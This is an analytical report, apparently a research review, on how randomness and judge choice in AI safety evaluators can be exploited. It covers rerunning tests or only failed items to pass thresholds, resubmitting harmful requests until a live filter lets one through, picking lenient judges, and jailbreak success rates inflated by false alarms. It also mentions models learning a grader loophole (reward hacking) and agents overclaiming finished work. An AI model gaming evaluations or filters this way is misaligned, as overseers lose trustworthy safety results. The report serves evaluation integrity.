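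With a flip rate of 5%, two runs of a 20-item test would typically differ by about 5 percentage points. The difference shrinks with the square root of the number of items, to 1.6 points with 200 items and 0.5 points with 2,000.

Safety data from *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) provide a check on this. The paper asked 11 older judges which reply was safer in each of 2,303 pairs, and repeated the test at temperature 0. GPT-4 Turbo was the least consistent and changed 5.7% of its votes. The formula predicts that a model's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, would typically move by 0.5 percentage points, which matches the observed change. For the other judges, between 0% and 4.2% of votes changed, and no win rate moved by more than 0.6 points. The paper notes that competing models' scores often differ by less than this, so it recommends averaging several runs.

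Smaller tests are noisier, as the formula predicts. *0%, 45%, or 99%* reports further reruns in which up to 13 of 100 verdicts changed, partly because some of the tested models wrote new replies. The overall success rate of the attacks varied by no more than 3 percentage points, but a difference of that size could decide whether a system with a 4% success rate meets a 5% limit.

Some of Ayyagari's rankings stayed the same between runs, and others changed. Gemini put the same models in its top one, top three and top five in all ten runs. Each judge also reached the same verdict in every run on whether a model beat the reference answers overall. But two Llama models with win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on AlpacaEval 2 were so close that their order changed in four of Gemini's ten runs. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

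Haiku changed only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts between identical runs, yet the top five models in its ranking differed in at least 36% of pairs of runs. Two models were almost tied for fifth place, so one or two changed verdicts could decide which of them made the top five.

Judge noise is only one source of uncertainty in a model's overall score. In Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were too close to separate statistically. Ayyagari estimates that a perfectly consistent judge would have left just as many unresolved, because the 500 prompts are only a sample of what users might ask. Rerunning a judge makes its verdicts on those prompts more certain, but does not show how the models would do on different ones.

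Some measures of stability are also easy to satisfy. When the sycophancy judge's temperature rose from 0 to 1, its scores became much noisier, but the correlation between its ranking and the intended level of flattery stayed at about 0.88. The test used replies from three widely separated levels (strong disagreement, neutral and extreme flattery), so the judge could add or subtract a point without confusing them. The result would be less reassuring for a safety test in which many replies scored close to the threshold.

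Noise cancels out less when many verdicts change in the same direction. This may happen if a provider updates a model between two runs or sends a whole run to a faulty server. Grading several items in one call could have a similar effect. The judge in *The Safety Operator* received 20 replies at a time, so an unusual reading of the instructions could affect all 20. Testing more items in the same run would not remove this kind of error.

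### Separating reruns from changes in the setup

A flip rate gives testers a baseline for checking whether something else affects the verdict. If an attack changes 5% of a judge's decisions but identical reruns change 8%, the attack may have done nothing. Li and colleagues check their attack results against this baseline. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* subtracts it when measuring how rewording a safety policy changes verdicts. One version of the experiment used six unchanged runs of each item, which gave 15 pairs per item. It also included a new set of three runs, collected at the same time, in case the providers had updated the models since the original test.

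*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) compared the effect of rerunning a public-service task with the effect of changing its setup. GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, such as health or crime. Across five identical runs at temperature 0, any two runs disagreed on an average of 2.78% of labels, and 65 questions (5.42%) changed topic at least once. For those 65 questions, two runs therefore disagreed about 51% of the time, compared with roughly 40% for the unstable items in Ayyagari's study. The different number of runs could explain this gap. If all splits were equally common, the expected rate would be 50% with five runs and 41% with the number Ayyagari used. The unstable items in the two studies therefore seem to have been about equally unpredictable.

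Changing the setup had a larger effect than rerunning it. Yorke compared eight reasonable configurations, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning first. The seven alternatives disagreed with the default on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels, and 24.3% of the questions got more than one label across the eight. Accuracy against human coders' labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. Yorke ran the identical repeats about five months after the other tests and did not fix the model version, so a model update may account for part of the gap between the effects of rerunning and changing the setup.

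Yorke also tested a rule that sends any label with a probability score below 0.99 to a human reviewer. It flagged 36.0% of outputs in the default configuration, and between 0.9% and 41.0% across all eight. This range reflects different setups, not identical reruns. The 0.9% came from a configuration in which GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before it gave a label. Yorke warns that the software may have read the score from a word in the reasoning instead of the final label, so the low figure does not show that GPT-4o was more certain. A threshold of 0.99 therefore means little unless the organisation also explains how it obtains the score.

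Leaving unstable items out of a test can make an evaluator look more accurate. When Yorke kept only the 908 questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. Agreement also didn't guarantee accuracy, since the configurations' shared label differed from the human coders' label on 191 of the 908 questions.

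### Variation in the tested model

The tested model's behaviour can vary more than the judge's verdicts. In *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. An AI judge then labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label, and 5% to 12% did even at temperature 0.

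Larsen calls these figures flip rates, but they count prompts whose label changed at least once. The closest figure in Ayyagari's study is the 12.5% of items on which Gemini changed its verdict, not Gemini's 4.9% flip rate. Larsen's measure also counts a prompt the same whether one run differed from the rest or many did. One prompt asked for copyrighted text and got two refusals, 11 partial answers and seven full ones in 20 runs. Of the 190 possible pairs of runs, 2 × 11 + 2 × 7 + 11 × 7 = 113 differed, or 59%. If the prompt had got 19 refusals and one full answer, only 10% of pairs would have differed.

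Some of the instability comes from how the labels divide up the answers. When Larsen merged partial help with full compliance, the average share of prompts whose label changed fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Merging partial help with refusals instead reduced it to 11.4%. The changes were also concentrated where the right response is unclear. About 89% of 112 copyright requests were highly unstable, meaning that no label applied to at least 80% of the answers, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. All four models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, so larger models may behave differently.

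To see how much of the variation came from the judge, Larsen looked for cases where a model had written exactly the same answer more than once. Any difference in the labels for those answers must come from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0. The judge labeled the two answers differently in 0.44% of identical pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B.

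At temperature 0, 81 of Qwen's 876 prompts received more than one label. In at least nine of those cases, all five of Qwen's answers were identical, so the variation came only from the judge. The true number may be higher, since this method can't detect the judge's noise when the answers differ even slightly.

The judge's flip rate was about eight times as high on Qwen's answers as on Llama's, even though its instructions and settings were the same. A flip rate therefore depends on the answers being judged as well as the judge, so a tester who measures it on one model's answers can't assume it will hold for another's.

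## How can a changing verdict be used to pass a threshold?

Anyone who can get several verdicts on the same system and use only the best one will pass more often than the system deserves.

### Repeated attempts on one item

If an item passes with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one pass is therefore:

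1 − (1 − p)^n

Someone who resubmits a harmful request to a live filter needs only one pass. If the filter stops the request nine times in ten, the request has a 65% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts.

The same formula can make a system look less safe than it is. Some automated attacks try many prompts and count as successful if the judge calls any of the replies harmful. If the judge has a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would wrongly report success in 63% of attacks that make 100 attempts, even if every reply was harmless. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) recommends separating the results of these attacks from those of single-attempt attacks, and checking apparent successes by hand.

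The formula assumes that p stays the same and that attempts are independent, but real attempts are often correlated. If a service stores its first verdict and returns it each time, ten attempts are no more likely to pass than one. Shared conditions can also link attempts. Suppose an item has a 20% chance of passing on half of all days and no chance on the others, perhaps because of a server fault. Its average chance is still 10%, but the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts on the same day is 45%, compared with the 65% the formula gives.

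An average over many items can mislead in a similar way. If one item in ten always passes and the rest always fail, the pass rate is 10%, but resubmitting the failed items achieves nothing.

### A release test with 200 items

The earlier test had 200 items and a threshold of 190. In this version, 180 items always pass and each of the other 20 passes with probability 0.4. The expected score is 180 + 20 × 0.4 = 188, so the system should fail. It passes if at least ten of the 20 uncertain items pass, which happens in 24% of runs. If the developer runs the whole test five times and keeps the best result, the chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.755^5, or 75%.

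This advantage grows with the variation in the score. Here the standard deviation is √(20 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 2.2 items. The highest of five random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of five runs should score about 188 + 1.16 × 2.2 = 190.5. The average of the five runs would usually be near 188, and the system would fail.

Each additional run raises the expected highest score by less. The expected highest score is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean for 16 runs and about 2.5 for 100. Reporting only the highest score overstates how the system typically scores, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

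When a developer compares different versions of a system, part of the winner's lead may be real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the part that is luck:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the versions' measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum for that number of draws (1.16 for five). If the five "versions" are reruns of one unchanged system, h² is zero and all of the 2.5-item gain is luck. If half the variance came from real differences, half the gain would be real.

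Hu and Tang measured the effect in AI models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored higher on a small test. When the test had 16 questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the models' accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Fixed rules graded the answers, so the luck came mainly from which questions were in the test. A noisy judge would add another source of luck.

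### Ways to get a favourable result

Rerunning only the failed items is much more effective than rerunning the whole test. In the 200-item example, each uncertain item has a 40% chance of passing on the first run. If the developer reruns every failure once and counts a later pass as a pass, that chance rises to 1 − 0.6², or 64%, and the expected score is almost 193.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of passing: best full run | Chance of passing: rerun failed items only |
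|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 43% | 94% |
| 3 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 75% | over 99.99% |

In a full rerun, any item that passed earlier could now fail. Rerunning only the failures keeps the passes that were due to luck while giving the failed items another chance to pass.

A developer can also stop at the first full run that passes. This is as likely to succeed as completing a fixed number of runs and keeping the best, but takes less work. The example system would need about four runs on average.

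Submitting many near-identical versions has the same effect and can look like normal development. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered two identical copies of a model in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was well within the margin of error of about 20 points on each score, but a company allowed to publish only the higher score would still have gained four places. They also found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. These scores came from human voters, but choosing the highest of several noisy scores works the same way with AI evaluators.

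Near-identical versions give less advantage than the same number of independent attempts because they tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026) calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related versions can be worth between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar their scores are.

Choosing the evaluator after seeing the results can change the outcome more than rerunning the same evaluator. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' replies to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them with 12 different prompts that all used the same definition of harm. Depending on the prompt, the judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful. Even prompts that differed only in wording gave results up to 20.1 percentage points apart.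 Zhang did not establish which prompt was the most accurate, so a developer could defend almost any of them.

Someone who wants a system to pass can also switch to a more lenient judge model. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), by a group at the University of Stuttgart, tested judges on deciding whether answers to questions were correct. Leniency differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between models, although design choices rarely affected accuracy much. Two judges can be about equally accurate even if one wrongly passes many answers and the other wrongly fails many, so high accuracy does not show that someone chose the judge fairly.

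Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how much such choices can change results in social science, where researchers use AI models to label texts. They had 18 models label the same texts, using several versions of each prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant result.

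Finally, a developer can run a test several times and report only one run. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the same four model versions twice on 200 prompts, with the models always choosing the most likely token. The versions gave 14, 25, 11 and 20 unsafe replies in the first run, and their ranking changed in the second. The models had written different replies, and regrading the saved replies suggested that the judge was consistent. One version looked unusually safe in the second run, but not in the first or in a larger test with eight replies per prompt. A reader who saw only the second run could not have known that this version's advantage was luck.

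### Reruns without bad intent

Ordinary debugging can produce the same bias. Suppose the developer of the 188-point system changes its instructions after each failure and tests it again. If the changes do nothing, each new run still has a 24% chance of passing. Within five useless changes, there is a 75% chance that one will seem to work, and the developer may sincerely believe that this change fixed the problem.

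AI agents that improve themselves can make this mistake without human involvement. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) had a separate AI model propose changes to small models' instructions and kept any change that raised a small model's score on 40 problems. Even when there was no large improvement to find, this rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per experiment. Between 72% and 100% of these brought no benefit on new problems, and the weakest model became 4.9 percentage points less accurate. ZayxShawn compares this to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and keeps the one that gives a significant result.

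Software engineers also routinely rerun "flaky" tests, which sometimes fail with no change to the code. Gradle, which makes software build tools, recalls that its developers used to rerun a build "again and again, hoping to be lucky". Some tools automate this. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Automatic test retry*, Android's testing software can repeat a failed test until it passes or reaches a limit, and it reports a pass if a repeat succeeds. A stricter mode repeats every test and fails it if any attempt fails. With three attempts, a test that has a 40% chance of passing each attempt would pass 78% of the time in the first mode and 6% in the second.

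Retries make sense if most failures are accidental and almost no passes are. A lost network connection can make a working program fail, but broken code seldom passes a good test by chance. A noisy AI evaluator can wrongly pass or wrongly fail a system by chance, so there is no reason to question its failures more than its passes.

Retries can hide real faults even in ordinary software. Gradle warns that a reliable test of unreliable code looks exactly like a flaky test, and Google's testing blog warns that taking flaky tests out of the release process can hide a real bug. Retries can hide faults in a chatbot too. Suppose it gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of five. If a tester reruns the prompt and gets a safe reply, the first failing result was still correct, and a fifth of users who ask the question will get the dangerous advice.

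### Lucky passes in training data

Developers also use AI evaluators to choose training examples, commonly by generating many replies and keeping those that pass. Suppose a model answers a difficult request safely 20% of the time, and the evaluator passes 95% of safe replies and 5% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 replies, it would pass 190 safe ones and 40 unsafe ones, so 17% of the examples kept would be unsafe. If only 2% of the replies were safe, it would pass 19 safe ones and 49 unsafe ones, so 72% of the examples kept would be unsafe.

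Generating more replies doesn't reduce these shares, because safe and unsafe examples accumulate in the same proportion. By contrast, according to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), wrongly rejected replies only mean that the developer has to generate more to get enough good ones.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same problem in programming. They had models keep writing programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then checked the passing programs with more thorough tests. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the basic tests despite being wrong. Problems that took more attempts also tended to be harder, so a program that passed after many attempts was more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program did any harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even ignoring the expense of generating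 them.

Random errors do less damage in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for replies that pass, making similar replies more likely. A bad reply that passes by chance pushes the model in the wrong direction, but training combines many verdicts. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the model should keep improving as long as the grader passes good answers more often than bad ones. In this analysis, random errors slow learning but do not change the final result. However, real training stops after a limited time, and random errors can then lower the final accuracy, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies.

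Errors that a model can trigger deliberately are more dangerous, because training reinforces whatever triggers them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the grader accepted any wrong answer containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, versus 85.6% under a correct grader. When another trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. Randomness can therefore make a loophole harder to learn, even though it makes a fixed threshold easier to pass through repeated attempts.

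### When repetition pays

Selecting a passing verdict from repeated attempts works best when the system is close to the threshold, each attempt takes little time or money, the developer can see each verdict, and nobody counts the attempts.

A result close to the threshold needs only a small random change in verdicts to pass. Baumann and colleagues found that AI labels led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases even with the best models they tested, and in nearly 70% when the result was close to the usual cutoff for statistical significance. By contrast, a consistent judge leaves little to exploit. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used a judge to check whether AI agents admitted that they had left work unfinished. The judge graded each of 774 cases eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of them. Choosing one of the eight verdicts at random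 for each case changed the main results by less than one percentage point, so rerunning the judge on every case would rarely help a system several points short of a threshold.

Each attempt takes time and money and risks being noticed. Regrading a saved reply takes one call to the judge, while a full release test may need thousands of new conversations. Beyer and colleagues point out that a provider may spot and block a user who sends many very similar prompts.

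A developer who reruns an evaluation until it passes needs to know when a run has passed, and seeing detailed scores allows other exploits. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) simulated a contest that showed entrants the score of every submission. By combining submissions that had scored slightly above 50%, an entrant could reach a displayed score of 80% within about 1,000 submissions. The paper suggests showing a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best.

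Outsiders cannot tell how much evidence a pass provides unless they know how many attempts were made. Suppose an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing a test. A pass on a single run is fairly strong evidence that a system is safe, but over 14 secret runs the unsafe system would have a 51% chance of passing at least once. Yang and Chen note that outsiders see only the winning score. They therefore calculate how many hidden attempts there could have been without undermining the result, under different assumptions about how similar the attempts were.

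### Why a clearly unsafe system gains little

Noise can raise a score only by changing the verdicts on uncertain items. In the earlier example, all 20 uncertain items had to pass, so keeping the best of 1,000 full runs would give only a 0.1% chance of meeting the threshold. If one of those 20 items always failed, the system could never meet it.

Zhang's results show a similar limit on what choosing the judge's prompt can achieve. If a rule allowed at most 10% harmful replies, DeepSeek V3 would fail with all 12 prompts and GPT-4.1 would pass with all 12. GLM-5 would pass with two and fail with ten, so its developer would have the most to gain from choosing the prompt after seeing the results.

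Rerunning only the failed items can help a much worse system pass if the judge's errors are random. Suppose 180 items always pass and the other 20 each have a 10% chance of passing. A full run would pass the test about seven times in a million, but allowing up to seven attempts per item would raise the chance to about 66%. If the judge instead failed those 20 items every time, as it should for plainly dangerous replies, no number of reruns would help. Such a system could still pass if the judge were consistently biased in its favor.

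Live filters offer less protection against persistence because the user needs only one pass. If a harmful request has a 0.1% chance of getting through on each independent attempt, it has about a 50% chance of getting through at least once in 700 attempts. That is a lot for a person typing by hand, but not for an automated program if the provider does not limit or count its attempts.

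## Has evaluator noise distorted real safety results?

Errors by AI judges have distorted published safety results, and in one comparison they made the least effective attack look like the most effective. Most of the documented distortion comes from counting one favourable verdict among many or from changing the evaluator, and less comes from run-to-run variation alone. There is no publicly documented case of a company passing a safety or legal threshold by rerunning an AI evaluator.

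### False alarms that look like successful attacks

Researchers who study jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to answer harmful requests) usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply. Many of them count a request as a success if an AI judge flags any of the replies to it as harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* checked this practice against human judgment. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from a standard test set, and collected human labels for 6,642 replies that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. The human labelers agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%.

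One of the attacks, Best-of-N, sends the same request up to 10,000 times with small random changes to its characters. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge. It came last after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision for that attack, which is the share of flagged replies that were harmful. For example, suppose an attack has a 90% success rate according to the judge, but only 20% of its flagged replies are harmful. Its corrected rate is 18%, lower than the 30% for an attack with a 50% success rate and 60% precision.

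Best-of-N has the judge score thousands of different replies, and each one is a chance for a false alarm. This can inflate the success rate even if the judge is deterministic, because a judge that always repeats its verdicts can still be wrong about one of the replies. The result therefore shows the effect of selecting from many verdicts, not the effect of rerunning a judge on one reply.

The correction may understate the success of attacks that produce several flagged replies to the same request. If each flagged reply had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, there would be a 71% chance that at least one of five was harmful. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

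The paper's title refers to another result, that four other judges agreed with the human labels only slightly more often than a coin toss would. That result comes from unusually difficult replies, because StrongREJECT had already flagged all of them. The researchers didn't label the replies that StrongREJECT had cleared, so the study doesn't measure how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed.

A developer who wants a system to pass would benefit from those missed replies, while attack researchers benefit when the judge labels a reply "unsafe". Each extra attempt gives either group another chance of a helpful error. The two error rates can differ, however, so a judge that raises many false alarms may still give few false passes.

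### One reply, ten verdicts

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, come closer to measuring the effect of reruns. They tested four attacks on five open models, with two versions of Llama Guard 3 as judges. They asked the judge up to ten times and counted an attack as successful only if every verdict was "harmful".

Counting an attack as successful only when ten verdicts agreed lowered the measured success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For an attack called PAIR, in which one AI model keeps rewriting a request until another answers it, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks did not change.

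At a judge temperature of 0, asking the judge ten times gave exactly the same success rate as asking once. Raising the temperature to 1.0 lowered success rates under the ten-verdict rule by 15 to 54 points. The largest drop, from 86% to 32%, was for Crescendo, an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several messages. These results point to random sampling in the judge as the cause of the drops. If the tested models had been writing new replies each time, the results would probably have varied even with a perfectly consistent judge.

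These figures also show how much a developer could gain by grading each reply up to ten times and keeping any "safe" verdict. Every reply that didn't get ten "harmful" verdicts in a row got at least one "safe" verdict, so it could have passed this way. With PAIR, 4% of replies would pass if graded once and 20% if graded up to ten times, although the replies would be the same. With Crescendo, the share passing within ten gradings would be 14% with the judge at temperature 0 and 68% at temperature 1.0. A system with an 80% attack success rate would still fail any sensible safety test, but a similar gain could matter to a system close to its threshold.

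Some of the successes lost in the drop may have been real, although Monteuuis and colleagues describe it as a correction of inflated success rates. A reply that the judge flags as harmful 90% of the time may well be harmful, but it has only a 35% chance of getting ten "harmful" verdicts in a row. Without human labels, the drop shows how inconsistent the judge was, but not how many of the original successes were false.

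The drop also suggests that the inconsistency was concentrated in some of the replies. If every PAIR reply had a 96% chance of a "harmful" verdict, about 66% would have received ten in a row, but 80% did. Ayyagari's judges also gave stable verdicts on most items and very unstable ones on a few.

The exact sizes are uncertain because the paper describes its test set as having 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. If there were 10, each tested with five random seeds, a 12-point drop would be six changed results. Commercial judges may also vary at temperature 0, even though these locally run ones did not. When Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each at temperature 0, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its text exactly 98.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 58.5% of the time.

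### The same replies under another evaluator

Changing the evaluator can change a result much more than rerunning the same evaluator. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a free program that sends a model many kinds of attack and reports how often they succeed. By default, Garak mostly grades replies with fixed rules, such as searching for typical refusal phrases. The researchers saved about 23,000 replies from three models and regraded them with an AI judge, Grok 4.1.

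The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half of replies in six of them. In a category called "Misleading", which tests whether a model goes along with false claims, they disagreed on 97%. Both evaluators judged the same replies to the same attacks, so only the choice of evaluator could explain the disagreement.

To find out which evaluator was right, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, check the replies in the 22 categories. Its labels matched Grok's on 89% of the replies and those of Garak's default rules on 72%. GPT-5.2 isn't a perfect reference, but its labels matched a human's on 93% of a sample of 200. In the "Misleading" category, the default rules matched GPT-5.2 on only 2% of replies. Random guessing would have done far better, so the rules were consistently wrong, and rerunning them would have produced the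 same errors. In four categories, though, the default rules were more accurate than Grok.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) directly compared the effect of changing the judge with the effect of rerunning it. Three AI judges graded 141 replies to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, using five versions of the prompt and eight repeats. Differences in the judges' overall leniency accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. Random variation between repeats contributed less than 0.5%.

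Repeats matter so little here because the score is an average over many replies. Messing found that repeats on a single reply varied substantially, and that the variation depended on the subject. The variance was 0.001 for replies giving specialised advice, such as medical or legal, and 0.033 for those about sex crimes. For a safe-or-unsafe verdict, the flip rate is twice the variance, or about 0.2% and 6.6% respectively. A judge could therefore look very stable in a test dominated by one subject and much less stable in a test dominated by another.

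### Rankings survive noise better than scores do

Random errors often leave the ranking of models intact. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of models' safety across countries and cultures, simulated judge errors by randomly changing labels at the measured rates of disagreement between its labels. Across 1,000 simulations, the correlation between the original and new rankings averaged 0.93 to 0.98, depending on the assumed error rate. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order never changed.

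This is reassuring for someone choosing the safest of several models, but less so for someone checking whether one model meets a fixed limit. If random errors add three percentage points to every model's rate of unsafe replies, the ranking stays the same, but a model with a true rate of 4% scores 7% and fails a 5% limit. In Zhang's experiment, changing the judge's prompt moved one model's harmful-reply rate by 24 points, yet the rankings under different prompts had an average correlation of 0.89 (on a different scale from *XL-SafetyBench*'s).

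Rankings are less reliable when the judge's errors favour one competitor. Best-of-N went from first to last in *A Coin Flip for Safety* because it produced many more false alarms than the other attacks. The simulations in *XL-SafetyBench* changed labels at random, so they can't rule out a consistent bias, as the paper acknowledges.

### Selection can also preserve false passes

The studies of attacks concern false alarms. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the opposite error, in which a judge approves faulty work. The experiment was about programming, not safety. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short programs in batches of eight. Half of each program's score came from simple tests and half from an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The two highest-scoring programs were the starting point for the next batch. After 12 rounds, Gozel checked all 96 programs with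 hidden tests not used in the selection.

One task was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch. In one repetition of the experiment, 90 of the 96 programs received a high score but failed the hidden tests, and in another, 93 of 96 did. The winning program wrongly merged the range 1–2 with the range 3–4, which don't touch. The judge identified the line responsible, described what it did and gave it as a reason for a perfect score.

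The judge approved the faulty programs in the first round, so the selection process kept their mistake without having to search long for a weakness in the judge. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the judge, only four of the 96 programs got a high score despite failing the hidden tests. The difference is probably because Haiku solved the task correctly in all three attempts, while Opus did so in only one of three.

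The effect did not appear on every task. On another task, the judge wrongly passed 37 programs in one repetition and 41 in the other, but the final batches were correct both times. On the remaining two tasks, Sonnet wrote correct programs from the beginning. Selection produced lasting false passes only where the judge had the same misunderstanding as the model it was grading. Random variation in the verdicts contributed little, so this experiment is evidence about selection and bias rather than lucky reruns.

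### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The closest documented case of a company choosing from many noisy scores is Meta's testing on Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had 27 private models on the main ranking in March 2025, and Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that can interpret images. Google had ten private models on the main ranking between January and March, and academic groups had none. Companies could see their private scores and decide which model to release.

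The scores come from human votes and measure preference, not safety, but they depend partly on chance, as an AI judge's scores do. Singh and colleagues entered two identical models, and also two versions of another model, both of which had done well in internal tests. One version scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

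Arena, the company behind the ranking, disputes how much private testing helps. It calculates that choosing the best of 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had simulated gains of up to about 100 points, but Arena says that result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores vary. Arena also denies favouring large companies and says its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

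Neither side has published the scores of Meta's 27 versions, so outsiders can't tell how much Meta gained from selection. Optimisation played a part as well as luck. According to The Decoder, Meta acknowledged entering a version of Llama 4 optimised for the ranking, and the ordinary version later did significantly worse. Several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised.

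LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) still lets developers test several versions of a model before release and see the results privately. A model tested this way has a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after its release. The new votes help because the luck that made one version win doesn't carry over to them. A safety test that a developer runs once before release has no later results to correct for that luck.

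### No known case of rerunning to pass

No public report, court case or research paper appears to document a company rerunning an AI evaluator until a system met a safety or legal threshold. One of the nearest claims comes from the blogger nostalgebraist, who infers in a comment on Claude 4 in *nostalgebraist's shortform* that developers follow an unstated rule of training a model until it passes enough tests and then releasing it. This is an opinion about how companies work, and it concerns changing the model rather than grading the same model again.

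According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic has warned more broadly that safety evaluations can be easy to manipulate and difficult to reproduce, and that decisions about whether a model is ready for release can depend on them. Anthropic did not say in this warning that anyone had exploited these weaknesses.

If a company did rerun a test until its model passed, outsiders would have little chance of noticing. Developers normally test a model, fix the problems and test it again before release, as Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Successful repairs would also produce a series of failed runs followed by a pass. NPR also reports that outside evaluators have no uniform rules and less power than the companies they assess. Published documents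 may not help much, since *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* says that public information is too limited for a systematic analysis of whether companies test their models' abilities properly.

Repeating the test would not prove that the developer had run it more than once. In the earlier example with 200 items, the system's expected score was 188 and the threshold was 190. Suppose the developer reports 191. An outsider with full access could repeat the test many times, establish that the typical score is 188, and conclude that the system was lucky. But an honest developer who ran the test once would still score 191 or more about 13% of the time.

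Many results can give stronger evidence of selection than one. A single run reported without selection should score above the median of repeated runs about half the time. If a company published ten independent results, all of them would be above the median by chance only about once in 1,000 times. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) applied a similar check to embedding models, which convert text into numbers for uses such as search. It compared developers' published scores with the scores the models got using other reasonable prompts, and found that most published scores were above the median. The paper notes that this need not be deliberate, because a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development.

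Such a check requires access to the same model, test items and evaluator, which outsiders seldom have for safety tests. Without it, they can only ask how much hidden selection would undermine a result. Yang and Chen did this for 394 cases in which one model ranked just above another on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that uses tests with known answers. In 391 cases, the gap was too small to show that the higher model was better, even if its developer had tested only one version. One of the three remaining claims would lose its support if the developer had secretly tested three or more versions. They separately examined a claim from the leaderboard's second edition, which held up under every adjustment they displayed. These calculations cannot show how many versions a developer tested.

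The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that nobody does this. The practice may also be rare because companies have had little need for it, since they can release a model despite a poor score. A developer who wants a better score can also choose a more lenient judge or prompt, which is just as easy to present as a normal technical decision.

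## What does pinning the evaluator fix, and what does it leave open?

Pinning means fixing and recording everything that can change a verdict, from the model version to the chip it runs on. If a tester does this completely, the evaluator gives the same verdict every time it grades the same text, so nobody gains anything by rerunning it. The verdict can still be wrong, and a developer can still try for a different one by submitting a slightly different text.

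### What to record

Several entries below use a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. The hash changes if anyone alters even one character of the file.

| What to fix and record | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
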